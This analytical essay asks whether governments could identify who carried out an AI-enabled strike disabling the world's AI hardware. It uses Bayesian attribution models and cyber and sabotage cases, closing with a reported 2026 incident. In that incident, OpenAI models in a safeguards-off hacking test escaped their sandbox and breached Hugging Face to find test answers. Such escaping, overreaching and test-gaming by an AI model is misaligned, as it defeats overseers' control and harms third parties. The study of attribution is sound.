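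For some purposes, a rival might not care whether the company or its host state acted. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust one another's promises about superintelligence, and that American assurances of peaceful use, for example, would not comfort Russia. A claim that a private company had acted without permission would be a similar assurance. Even if it were true, the host state could seize the system, as the forum commenters who discussed pivotal acts expected it to. The rival would then face a government that had the AI, whether or not that government had ordered the strike.

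Whether the attacker was a company or its host state would matter more to a rival deciding what to demand. If a company had acted alone, the rival could ask the host state to arrest its managers and let inspectors in, and the state might be glad to cooperate because the attack had alarmed it too. Those demands would be unlikely to work if the government itself were responsible. A rival that blamed the state for a company's act could turn a possible partner into an enemy.

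### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

Critics and defenders of MAIM, the deterrent based on sabotage, have argued about how much states can know about one another's AI programmes. AI Frontiers published the fullest case that states know too little. Governments can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and none of these is visible from a satellite. Progress may also come too suddenly for intelligence agencies to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, several on more than one site, so a foreign agency would have to watch many places at once.

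The article suggests that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when China was actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. After a worldwide strike, a mistake like that would put an innocent actor on the list of suspects. The article also suggests that American agencies might miss a powerful new model design altogether, and that kind of mistake would leave the attacker off the list.

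Its main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, as did many American developers. This shows that capable observers can misjudge how far behind a rival is. The example is weaker evidence that somebody could take the lead unseen, because DeepSeek had not overtaken the best American models, and everyone learned of R1 when the company chose to release it.

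MIRI notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that further training or better tools can extend a finished model's abilities in unforeseen ways. Even a spy who obtained every document in a company might not learn whether its system could carry out the strike, because the company might not know.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will watch their rivals' AI projects anyway and can learn a good deal. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, and weak security at the laboratories makes spying easier. They say most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but regard this as a problem with any race to superintelligence rather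 than with their proposal, and they want inspections and other verification to supplement espionage eventually. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur.

Their reply may be good enough for MAIM without supporting the claim that an attacker could not stay anonymous, because that claim depends entirely on attribution. A state practising MAIM can act on a suspicion that a project has become dangerous, and if it is wrong, it has sabotaged a less advanced project than it thought. But a state trying to identify who carried out a strike has to compare all the possible attackers, including those it has watched least.

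Investigators would have more time than the agencies in the MAIM debate, which have to judge a rival's progress early enough to stop it. After a strike, they could spend months rereading intercepted messages, purchase records and staff records that had meant little before. They would also know that somebody had reached the capability, and could work out which of the projects they had been watching was most likely to have done so. They could not easily test the suspects' models, however, because the strike would have disabled most of the machines needed to run them.

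The list of suspects would also be longer if spies had good access to laboratories. If American and Chinese agencies can get far enough into a laboratory to learn what its best system can do, they may also be able to copy the system. Easier access would therefore make rivals more confident that a laboratory had the capability, but less confident that it was the only one that did.

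## From a list of suspects to a probability, and from a probability to a response

A government with a list of suspects has to decide how strongly to suspect each one, and whether the suspicion is strong enough to act on. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled both decisions mathematically. They had cyberattacks in mind, but the model suits any attack where the victim has to infer who did it.

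### How the model assigns guilt

The model has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender cannot see who had the opportunity. It sees only a signal, which stands for everything it learns about the event, such as which systems failed and what the malicious code looked like. The signal is noisy because attacks by different actors can look alike and an accident can look like an attack. The defender then chooses whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

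A defender can go wrong by missing an attack, by seeing an attack where there was none, or by blaming the wrong attacker. Nobody would miss a strike that disabled AI hardware worldwide, so only the other two errors matter here.

After a given signal, the probability that actor i is guilty is

βᵢ = γpᵢπᵢ ÷ [nπ₀ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ − π₀)]

where

- βᵢ is the probability that i carried out the attack, given the signal;
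- n is the number of possible attackers;
- γ is the probability that one of them gets an opportunity, so that each has a chance of γ/n;
- pᵢ is the probability that i attacks if it gets the opportunity;
- πᵢ is the probability that an attack by i would produce this signal;
- π₀ is the probability that the signal would appear although nobody had attacked;
- Σⱼ means the sum over all the possible attackers.

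This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. If we divide the top and bottom by n, the top is the probability that i attacks and produces the signal, and the bottom is the probability that the signal appears for any reason, including an accident.

If investigators can rule out natural causes, π₀ is zero, γ cancels out, and the formula becomes

βᵢ = pᵢπᵢ ÷ Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ

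Each suspect's probability of guilt is its product of p and π, divided by the sum of those products for all suspects. If every suspect were ten times as likely to attack, these probabilities would stay the same. Observers therefore need to know only how likely each suspect was to attack compared with the others, not how likely a worldwide strike was in the first place, which nobody could estimate well.

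### An illustrative calculation

Baliga and his co-authors give every attacker the same chance of an opportunity, which does not suit a strike that few actors could carry out. The example below therefore replaces p with the chance that an actor could carry out the strike, multiplied by the chance that it would have done so that year if able. All the figures are invented. The leader is the developer with the best AI, and the example treats it and its host state as one actor.

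| Suspect | Chance of being able | Willingness if able | Product | Share of guilt with equal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 49% |
| Second developer | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 20% |
| Rival state | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0030 | 29% |
| Hidden project | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2% |

"Equal signals" means that the evidence investigators find would have been equally likely whoever attacked. The products add up to 0.0102, so the leader's share is 0.0050 divided by 0.0102, or 49 per cent. The leader was five times as likely as the rival state to be able to strike, but is less than twice as likely to be guilty, because the rival state was three times as willing. If all four had been equally willing, the leader's share would have been 61 per cent.

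The example gives the rival state a higher willingness to attack because a state that is behind in AI could wipe out most of the leader's advantage by destroying everyone's hardware. A developer in the lead has more to lose, unless it can protect its own machines or fears AI enough to give them up.

An accident could also explain the failure. Suppose that an attack by any of the four would certainly have produced what observers saw, and that a year without an attack had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that looked the same. The probability of an accident would then be about 9 per cent, and the leader's share would fall to 45 per cent. An explanation that seemed very unlikely beforehand can still deserve some weight afterwards if all the others were unlikely too.

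The same is true of the hidden project. Leaving it off the list would raise the leader's share by only one percentage point. But if the hidden project's chance of being able to carry out the attack were really 0.2, its share would be 17 per cent and the leader's 42. Observers have the least information about that chance.

### Whose hardware survived

Suppose the leader's own data centres are still running after the strike. In the example, the probability of this is 0.8 if the leader is guilty and 0.1 if anyone else is. Multiplying the leader's product by 0.8 and the others by 0.1 raises the leader's share from 49 to about 88 per cent. The rival state falls to 7 per cent and the second developer to 4. This observation is stronger evidence against the leader than its head start in capability was.

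How much the survival of the leader's hardware shifts the probability depends on the ratio between 0.8 and 0.1. The 0.1, which is the chance that this hardware would survive someone else's attack, is open to dispute. A developer with the best AI may also have the best defences, and an attacker might spare its machines to make it look guilty. In an extension of the model, Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate actors who are already aggressive or easy to identify. If observers raised the 0.1 to 0.4, the leader's share of the probability would be 66 per cent instead of 88.

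If the leader's hardware also failed, the leader's probability of guilt would drop to 18 per cent, because on the original figures that failure has a probability of 0.2 if the leader is guilty and 0.9 if it is not. The rival state would become the main suspect at 48 per cent, although nobody would have learned anything new about it.

Baliga and his co-authors discuss a similar case, in which the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack containing the code is certainly North Korean. But when an attack comes from North Korean servers without the code, American officials have more reason to doubt that North Korea was responsible, because a North Korean attack would probably have contained it. They become less willing to retaliate, and North Korea becomes more willing to attack. In the simplest version of the example, the attacker strikes a quarter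 of the time before the discovery, and the paper's figures imply that this rises to a third afterwards.

If governments treated surviving hardware as a sign of guilt, a developer planning a strike would have a reason to destroy its own visible data centres and rely on hidden machines. It might accept that loss if it expected suspicion to fall from 88 per cent to 18 per cent.

### When more actors have the capability

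The gaps between released models suggest that other developers soon catch up with a new capability. Suppose the strike in the example comes some months later, when the second developer and the rival state each have a 0.4 chance of being able to carry it out. If nothing else changes and the signals are equal, the leader's share falls to 24 per cent and the rival state's rises to 57 per cent.

The leader is still the actor most likely to have had the capability. It has stopped being the main suspect only because the example makes the rival state three times as willing. With equal willingness, the leader would have 38 per cent, and the rival state and the second developer 30 per cent each. Capability had narrowed the suspects to four, but once three of them were about equally likely to have it, the choice among them depended on motive and on whose hardware had survived. If the leader's machines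 were still running in this later case, its share would go back up to 71 per cent.

The inference from capability is therefore strongest when one actor is far ahead. When no actor is far ahead, some of people's certainty would come from their opinions of the suspects' motives, which are weak evidence. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article on how investigators link hackers to governments, warns that reasoning from who benefits can produce false accusations, because motives in cyberspace are "as ubiquitous as means" and even more idiosyncratic. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* finds that uncertainty just after a cyberattack encourages people to blame familiar enemies.

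A government might estimate its rival's willingness at 0.03 in this way. The figure could come from intelligence about the rival's plans, or from decades of hostility that have little to do with AI. The formula uses the figure the same way in either case, and the final percentage looks equally precise.

### How sure a defender has to be

The model also has a rule for when to retaliate. The defender gains yᵢ from retaliating against attacker i if i is guilty. If i is innocent, the defender still gets yᵢ but pays a cost of 1 for its mistake. The expected result of retaliating is therefore yᵢ minus the probability that i is innocent, and the defender should retaliate when

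yᵢ > 1 − βᵢ

The harm of hitting the wrong target is fixed at 1, so y measures the benefit of hitting the right target relative to that harm. If y is 0.3, a response is worthwhile only if the probability of innocence is below 30 per cent, so the probability of guilt must exceed 70 per cent.

The defender would not retaliate against the leader in the example at a 49 per cent probability of guilt, or against the rival state in the later case at 57 per cent. It would retaliate against the leader at 88 per cent, the probability when the leader's hardware has survived. If observers think that someone may have spared that hardware to frame the leader, the probability is 66 per cent and the defender would hold back. In the later case, the probability that the leader is guilty is 71 per cent if its hardware has survived, and the decision to retaliate would depend on guesses that nobody could defend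 to within one percentage point.

Governments would use different thresholds. If the host state picks the wrong company, it can apologise and pay compensation. A mistake does it little harm compared with the benefit of finding the attacker, so y might be 0.6, and a suspicion of 49 per cent would be enough. For a foreign government considering a missile strike on a nuclear-armed state, a mistake could be catastrophic, so its y might be 0.01 and it would need to be 99 per cent sure. The host state, which the forum commenters expected to raid the developer, therefore needs the least proof.

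Baliga and his co-authors assume that y is always below 1, which means a defender never gains by retaliating against someone it knows is innocent. That is sensible for most cyberattacks, but the commenters expected governments to seize an AGI because they wanted it. A government that would gain from taking over an innocent developer's system has a y above 1 and would act whatever the probability of guilt. The strike on AI hardware would give it an excuse, and attribution would matter only to the developer.

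When y is above one half, a defender may retaliate against more than one suspect for the same attack. With a y of 0.75, it would need a suspicion of only 25 per cent, and in the first version of the example it would hit both the leader and the rival state, even though only one of them can be guilty in the model. The response can also be partial, because the model's mathematics works equally well if the defender chooses how hard to retaliate instead of whether to. A half-convinced government might demand inspections or impose sanctions while it looked for better evidence.

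### How suspicion of one actor affects the others

The suspects' probabilities of guilt always add up to 100 per cent, so evidence against one actor makes the others less suspect. Baliga and his co-authors regard this as their main finding. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it more readily and the other attackers less readily, so they become more aggressive too. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Baliga gives the example of the United States expecting attacks from Russia: "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

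A developer whose executives talked openly about pivotal acts could provide this kind of cover. Suppose such talk led observers to raise their estimate of the leader's willingness in the example from 0.01 to 0.03. If the signals were equal, the leader's share would rise to 74 per cent and the rival state's would fall to 15. The leader would pass the 70 per cent threshold before anyone had examined a broken chip, and the rival state could strike with much less fear of blame.

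Another result in the paper partly favours the leader. In the model, an actor attacks only if its gain exceeds the extra risk of retaliation from attacking, so an actor that expects everyone to blame it needs a better reason to strike. Baliga and his co-authors show that this narrows the differences between attackers. When all attacks are equally easy to trace, the naturally more aggressive actor still attacks more often and remains the more likely culprit, but by less than its temperament alone would suggest. If everyone believed that a strike would expose the leading developer, an innocent leader could fairly argue that it had more reason than anyone to hold back.

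That defence would not persuade a government that thought the leader was beyond deterrence. Also, in the model, an attacker loses 1 if it suffers retaliation, so an attacker that gains more than 1 strikes even when retaliation is certain. Someone who sincerely believed that a rival's AI was about to kill everyone would care far more about preventing that than about staying out of prison. Anonymity would be useful to such a person, but they would be willing to attack without it.

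Governments can influence all this by announcing in advance how they will respond. The paper finds that a defender does better if it can commit beforehand, though not by promising to retaliate more after every attack. Wolitzky told MIT News that the best policy in some sense commits a government to retaliate more after the clearest signals, while promising to do so every time increases the risk of retaliating after false alarms. For an attack on AI hardware, a government might promise a severe response against any developer whose machines had suspiciously survived, and a slower one if everything had failed. An attacker would also learn from the promise exactly which evidence to avoid leaving.

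### When the attacker can hit back

The model omits an attacker that can destroy the defender or frighten it into doing nothing. In the model, the defender can always retaliate, retaliation always hurts the target, and the target never strikes again. Yudkowsky's remark that machines able to melt GPUs could probably melt other things describes an attacker for which none of these assumptions holds.

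If the guilty party responds to retaliation by doing 0.4 of harm to the defender, and the benefit of punishing it stays at 0.3, then even a defender certain of the attacker's guilt loses 0.1 by retaliating. More evidence would not change this. Whenever the harm from a second attack exceeds the benefit of punishing the first, identifying the attacker does not lead to punishment.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, study this situation directly. In their "blame game", an attacker is either vulnerable or not. Blaming a vulnerable attacker hurts it and benefits the victim. Blaming an invulnerable one does it no harm and costs the victim something, either because the attacker retaliates or because the victim has exposed its own weakness. A victim that is unsure which kind of attacker it faces should assign blame only if the probability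 that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

v* = (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here C is the loss from blaming an invulnerable attacker, g the gain from blaming a vulnerable one, and n the loss from doing nothing, such as public anger at a passive government. (This n is not the number of attackers in the other model.) With invented values of 4 for C, 2 for g and 1 for n, the threshold is 50 per cent. If C is 100 instead, the threshold rises to 97 per cent. Before blaming the owner of a machine that had just disabled the world's AI hardware, a government would have to be almost sure that the owner could do nothing worse.

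In the blame game, an invulnerable attacker always attacks, and better attribution does not stop it. A victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable assigns blame only if staying silent would be worse for it. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Syria, which did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility under construction there, let alone blame Israel. Retaliating might have led to a wider conflict, and accusing Israel without retaliating would have made Syria look weak.

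Governments that kept quiet after a strike on AI hardware might therefore still know who did it. The commenters could be wrong to expect an arrest even if the argument against anonymity is correct about what governments would know.

*Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden, 2020) also lists victims that could not retaliate among its exceptions. Blagden accepts that threats cannot deter an attack that reliably removes the victim's ability to retaliate, for example by disabling the command of its nuclear weapons. He thinks such an attack would be hard to achieve, because the attacker would have to be sure in advance that it would work. Disabling AI hardware would not by itself affect missiles or submarines, so nuclear powers could still retaliate unless the attacker had also reached their weapons, though they could not easily know whether it had.

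### Why large attacks are harder to keep anonymous

Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that the difficulty of tracing a cyberattack depends on what is at stake. Few victims will pay for a long investigation into a minor theft, and few governments will risk a conflict over one. People who doubt that investigators can trace cyberattacks often have such small attacks in mind. After an attack on something valuable, victims and governments will spend far more on finding the attacker and accept greater risks to punish it. An ambitious attack also takes more preparation and has to deceive more people for longer, so the attacker has more chances to make a revealing mistake. Lindsay uses a formal model to explain why anonymous attacks are common against low-value targets but rare against high-value ones.

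Blagden also argues that as attacks become more severe, victims become more determined to punish them and fewer actors are capable of them. A worldwide strike would be an extreme case of both. Every major government would investigate, using its own intercepted messages, informants and captured code.

Further investigation can produce more signals, and each independent signal multiplies the odds. With the leader's hardware still running, the odds in the example are a little under 8 to 1 that the leader is guilty. If investigators then found an unrelated clue that was three times as likely if the leader was guilty as if anyone else was, the odds would rise to about 23 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. A few moderate clues can take a government from suspicion to near certainty, provided that they are independent. Reports from three agencies that rely on the same informant count as only one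 clue.

Lindsay's argument applies less well to the attacker imagined here. High-value anonymous attacks may be rare because the expectation of punishment deters would-be attackers. If so, we can infer little from their rarity about an attacker who doesn't care about punishment. The link between ambition and mistakes also comes from operations run by people, who get tired, reuse tools and talk. An AI good enough to disable the world's AI hardware might make fewer such mistakes, although nobody has seen one attempt anything comparable.

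### Threatening an attacker without knowing its name

Blagden's main argument is that a victim may not need to know who attacked it to retaliate. Retaliation works by damaging things the attacker values, such as its territory, wealth or political aims. During the Cold War, nobody had to separate these from the attacker's identity, because Soviet cities belonged only to the Soviet Union. But several actors can share an interest, and a victim can damage that interest without knowing which of them attacked.

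The victim can infer what the attacker values from the purpose of the attack. Blagden defines coercion as imposing costs on someone to change their behaviour. An attacker cannot do this without making at least roughly clear what change it wants, and that reveals one of its interests. If a NATO member launched an untraceable cyberattack on Russia, Russia could retaliate against something all NATO members value, which would hurt the guilty member along with the rest. If that member foresaw this, it might not attack.

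His main example is Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran could not be sure from motive alone which country was behind it, but every plausible suspect cared about the security of America's allies in the Middle East. According to Blagden, Iran retaliated against Israel, the United States and Saudi Arabia, and it failed to deter such attacks because it was militarily weak, not because it didn't know who the attacker was.

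Blagden admits that this approach punishes the innocent. It can also make new enemies and turn world opinion against the victim of the original attack. Lindsay, whom he cites on this point, calls punishing many for the crimes of a few unpopular and potentially counterproductive. Blagden replies that a state with enough power and enough at stake may still judge the response worthwhile.

A strike on AI hardware need not be coercive in Blagden's sense. The attacker makes no demand and doesn't need to change anyone's mind, because people without working chips cannot build a dangerous AI whatever they decide. Blagden recognises that Stuxnet too was meant to wear down a capability rather than send a message. He still counts it as coercive because, he argues, the states behind it went on to exploit Iran's setback in their dealings with Iran. If a developer destroyed the GPUs and then asked for nothing,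 its victims would have no such second step to observe.

Even so, the strike would reveal that the attacker wanted other people's AI development to stop. The most obvious way for the victims to thwart that goal would be to start building AI again, which they would probably want to do anyway. Threatening to do so would therefore add little, and the victims could not carry out the threat if the attacker could repeat the strike.

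The attacker's deeper motive might be even harder to use. If the attacker wanted to prevent human extinction, every victim shares that interest, and no government can threaten it without threatening its own people. Blagden notices a milder form of this problem with activists who hack to expose secrets. They value openness in public life, and the population that the government is supposed to protect may value it too.

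His argument is much stronger if the attacker wanted to win. An actor that stopped everyone else's AI and kept its own would have revealed an interest in being the only one with AI. Other governments could threaten that interest by demanding access to the surviving system or by preparing to destroy the data centres it runs on. But they would know what to target only because one actor's hardware had survived, which would already have identified the attacker.

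Blagden also proposes a test for suspects who say they were framed. An innocent suspect can give up whatever it appears to have gained from the attack, and this sacrifice gives the victim some reason to believe it. After a strike on AI hardware, a leader whose data centres had survived could switch them off or open them to foreign inspectors. A leader that had attacked in order to dominate would find this very hard to do.

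A guilty leader that had wanted only to stop AI would find the offer easy to make, since it would no longer need the advantage it was giving up. It might even welcome inspectors, as long as they did not find the machines it had kept in reserve. If observers thought an innocent leader three times as likely as a guilty one to make the offer, the leader's share in the example would fall from 88 to 72 per cent, still just above the threshold for retaliation. If they thought the attacker had acted out of fear of AI, they would have less reason to treat the offer as a sign of innocence, and the share would fall by less.

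## How well capability has identified attackers in past cases

Investigators have long treated an attacker's skill as a clue to its identity, especially after cyberattacks. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes the usual assumption that a more sophisticated attack is more likely to be the work of a government. Guitton and Korzak (2013) object in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* that sophistication may not be enough to establish where an attack came from. As *Honing Cyber Attribution* points out, governments sometimes help or hire non-state groups, so the people with the skill may not be the people who wanted the attack.

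### What counts as sophisticated

In 2015 the British telephone company TalkTalk called one breach of its systems "sophisticated and coordinated" and another "significant and sustained". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old, and the intruders in at least one of the breaches had reportedly used a method that was many years old. That year the security firm Kaspersky also used the word "sophisticated" for a group it named Equation, which was probably a division of the US National Security Agency. Ben Buchanan's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (Belfer Center, 2017) compares the two cases and remarks that the word does not distinguish between attackers if it is used for all of them.

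Victims and security firms have reasons to exaggerate an attacker's capability. A company that neglected basic precautions would rather tell its customers that nobody could have stopped the attack, and an insurer is more likely to pay for a breach that was beyond the company's control. Security firms get more attention for discovering a highly capable attacker. After an attack on AI hardware, the owners of disabled data centres would have the same reasons to exaggerate as other victims. A cloud company that had ignored a warning about a faulty component might prefer to blame a superhuman AI, and people who believed it would first suspect the leading AI developers.

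Buchanan suggests judging intruders by how they worked rather than by whether they succeeded. Skilled intruders tend to move quickly once they have access, make few basic mistakes and attempt more ambitious missions. Judged by its ambition, a strike that disabled AI hardware in every country would count as extremely sophisticated.

A simple attack reveals much less about the attacker. According to the Belfer Center paper, capable actors have good reason to use the least advanced tool that will do the job. Common tools are cheap and make it harder for investigators to tell users apart, while advanced tools lose their value once somebody discovers them. Researchers believe Equation used its tool for surviving a complete wipe of the victim's hard drive only five times. An easy attack therefore doesn't rule out a capable attacker, though investigators can still infer capability from a difficult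 one.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work of identifying an attacker into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they did. Operational analysts combine this with other intelligence to work out what kind of actor could have prepared the attack. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Certainty usually falls from one level to the next, because the questions get further from what an analyst can find on a computer.

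Capability is mainly evidence at the operational level, where it narrows the list of suspects. Investigators usually need a wide range of sources to name the attacker. Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American defence and research networks that came to light in 1998. A military task force combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, informants and old aerial images of suspect buildings, and eventually blamed the Russian government with reasonable confidence. In another of their examples, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike identified a hacker from personal details rather than evidence of his skill. The researcher linked the man's online nickname to his real name, then used his own photo albums to place him at the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

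Rid and Buchanan also warn that mathematical treatments of cyber conflict can hide a lack of insight behind false precision. That warning fairly applies to the percentages from a formula for guilt like the one Baliga and his co-authors use.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified computers at several American military bases. The United States was sending forces to the Gulf for possible air strikes on Iraq, which was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Some of the intruders' traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

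Officials suspected Iraq because it had an obvious motive, the timing fitted, and they thought only an organisation could have broken into so many bases at once. Investigators traced the connections through internet providers and within weeks found two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had been teaching them. All the computers had the same known flaw, and the bases had not installed the fix.

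The officials had mistaken the importance of the targets for the difficulty of the attack. Had they judged the difficulty correctly, they would have had thousands of hobbyists on their list of suspects and given Iraq's motive much less weight. The number of bases also misled them, because one method worked on all of them. AI hardware is more varied than those computers were, but after an attack on it, investigators would still have to check whether the machines had something in common.

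Moonlight Maze and Solar Sunrise both came to light in 1998, and both involved break-ins to American military networks. Moonlight Maze turned out to be the work of a foreign state, and Solar Sunrise the work of three young people. The Pentagon could not have distinguished the two kinds of attacker just from knowing that someone had broken in.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm is the best case for inferring an attacker from capability. Centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz were breaking down, and for more than a year nobody publicly connected the failures with an attack. Security researchers discovered the worm in mid-2010. According to Rid and Buchanan, researchers later found that an early version had existed since November 2005.

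Whoever wrote the code knew the technical details of Iran's centrifuges and of the equipment that controlled their speed. The code also used four or five software flaws unknown to the software's makers, an unprecedented number. Most tellingly, the attackers must have tested it on centrifuges of the same type, which are expensive and hard to obtain. Rid and Buchanan conclude that no non-state actor, and few governments, could have tested such a weapon, let alone built and used it.

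Only some of this was evidence of technical brilliance. The attackers learned about Natanz through espionage and obtained centrifuges through money and connections, so Stuxnet revealed the reach of a large intelligence service as much as the talent of its programmers. The code also contained hints of the attacker's legal system. Richard Clarke, a former White House official, thought the checks limiting damage to other machines looked like the work of "a team of Washington lawyers".

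Motive narrowed the list further, because few of the governments with the necessary resources wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme badly enough to sabotage it. The obvious suspects were the United States and Israel, together or separately. People who talked to the press supplied the details that convinced most observers. In January 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the worm, and in June 2012 it described a joint American and Israeli operation, based on interviews with officials. Neither government has formally admitted responsibility.

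Researchers also linked Stuxnet to a later spying program, Duqu, through rare code the two shared. They could be reasonably sure that the same people had written both programs, even though they didn't know who those people were.

Reasoning from capability correctly identified the attackers behind Stuxnet, although motive also helped and the proof is less complete than a confession or trial would have provided. The attack also revealed an unusual amount about who made it. The Belfer Center paper suggests that the attackers put a lot of effort into testing and less into concealing the code, which let outsiders study it in great detail. Stuxnet was also built for one type of machine in one plant, so its creators needed knowledge that very few people had. An attack on AI hardware everywhere would require less secret knowledge about any one site, so investigators might learn less from its design.

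### The 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software disabled the organisers' website and wireless network. Some spectators could not print their tickets. North Korea was the natural suspect because it had a record of destructive attacks on South Korean computers, and parts of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Some researchers saw similarities to the work of Chinese groups.

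Later that month American officials told the *Washington Post* that Russian military intelligence had carried out the attack and made it look North Korean. In March, Kaspersky reported that the strongest technical link to Lazarus did not fit the rest of the program, and concluded that somebody had planted it. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers with this and other attacks, and the British government blamed the same agency. Russia had a grievance against the Games because the International Olympic Committee had barred it from competing under its own flag over doping.

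Capability did little to identify Russia as the attacker, because several states, including North Korea and China, could also have disabled the network of a sports event. The forgers took advantage of this by copying the habits of a group that everyone already thought capable and willing. The forgery would have failed if nobody had believed that group could do it.

False flags of this kind don't always fool investigators for long. Rid and Buchanan say that an attacker can easily fake the language settings in its code or its working hours, but investigators who compare many independent traces have a good chance of finding one that doesn't match. Investigators can also suspect a false flag where there is none. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, one security firm claimed on linguistic evidence that the hackers were really Russian. The Belfer Center paper cites this as a case of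 a firm using a small amount of data to propose an elaborate deception that seems never to have happened.

### The Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions at a depth of 70 to 80 metres tore open three of the four Nord Stream gas pipes, which run along the Baltic seabed from Russia to Germany. Politicians and commentators quickly said that only a state could have carried out the attack, because it seemed to require military divers or submersibles and a large quantity of explosives. Many people in the West suspected Russia, and Russia accused Britain and the United States. In February 2023, the American journalist Seymour Hersh claimed that US Navy divers had planted the charges. In April, the prosecutor leading Sweden's investigation said his main theory was that a state-backed group was responsible.

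German investigators instead believe that about half a dozen people sailed from Rostock on the *Andromeda*, a chartered yacht about 15 metres long, and that divers from the crew placed the explosives. They found traces of explosive on board and followed forged passports and rental records to a group of Ukrainians. Italy arrested the suspected coordinator in August 2025 and handed him over to Germany in November. A Polish court refused to extradite another suspect, a diver, and released him.

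Who gave the orders is less certain. In a December 2025 ruling on the coordinator's detention, Germany's Federal Court of Justice thought it highly likely that a state had commissioned the attack. Ukraine's government has denied involvement. Nobody had stood trial by the end of 2025, so the detailed German account was still an accusation.

If that account is right, trained divers with civilian equipment and a hired boat were enough, and the people who said that only a state could have done it were wrong about the means. They may still have been right that a state was responsible, but for a bad reason, and most of them suspected the wrong state. They listed the countries with suitable navies, but should also have listed those that could find a few good divers. *Honing Cyber Attribution* identifies this weakness in using capability to tell states from other actors.

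In one respect, the case resembles a strike on AI hardware more than the cyberattacks do, because it was a physical act that almost everyone overestimated in the first few days. Observers could make a similar mistake after a worldwide strike by assuming, before anyone had examined the hardware, that only a superhuman AI could have damaged it.

### The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, for the first time, outsiders had to work out who was behind a serious attack that AI systems had carried out by themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents had run the whole campaign, taking many thousands of actions. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials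 used by the company's services.

Hugging Face named no suspect. It thought the agents ran on software made for security research but did not know which AI model had powered them, as eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* also reported. The company said the model could have been a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules, or an open-weight one without restrictions. It reported the attack to the police and hired outside investigators. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

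OpenAI had been testing its own models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off when the models escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Neither of Hugging Face's possibilities covered this, because both assumed that somebody was misusing a publicly available model. In its first public account of the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from late August, attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model, which was for internal research only. An investigator who listed only publicly available models as suspects would have left out the one responsible for most of the activity.

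### How OpenAI found out

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it. But Hugging Face did not learn who was responsible until the week of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026).

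OpenAI itself identified the attacker. Its technical report, published in August, dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and, while investigating, found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. It contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace them. On 20 July, after more investigation, OpenAI concluded that its models had probably carried out the attack that Hugging Face had described, and told Hugging Face. It announced this publicly the next day.

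OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about strange activity in the research network. Staff traced it to the same kind of hacking test but decided that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff shut down an internal software service after finding that agents had taken it over. The tests started again on 7 July. For about a week after the breach, OpenAI did not know that its own systems were responsible, even though it had better evidence than anyone else. If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it had attacked Hugging Face, the company could have said no in good faith.

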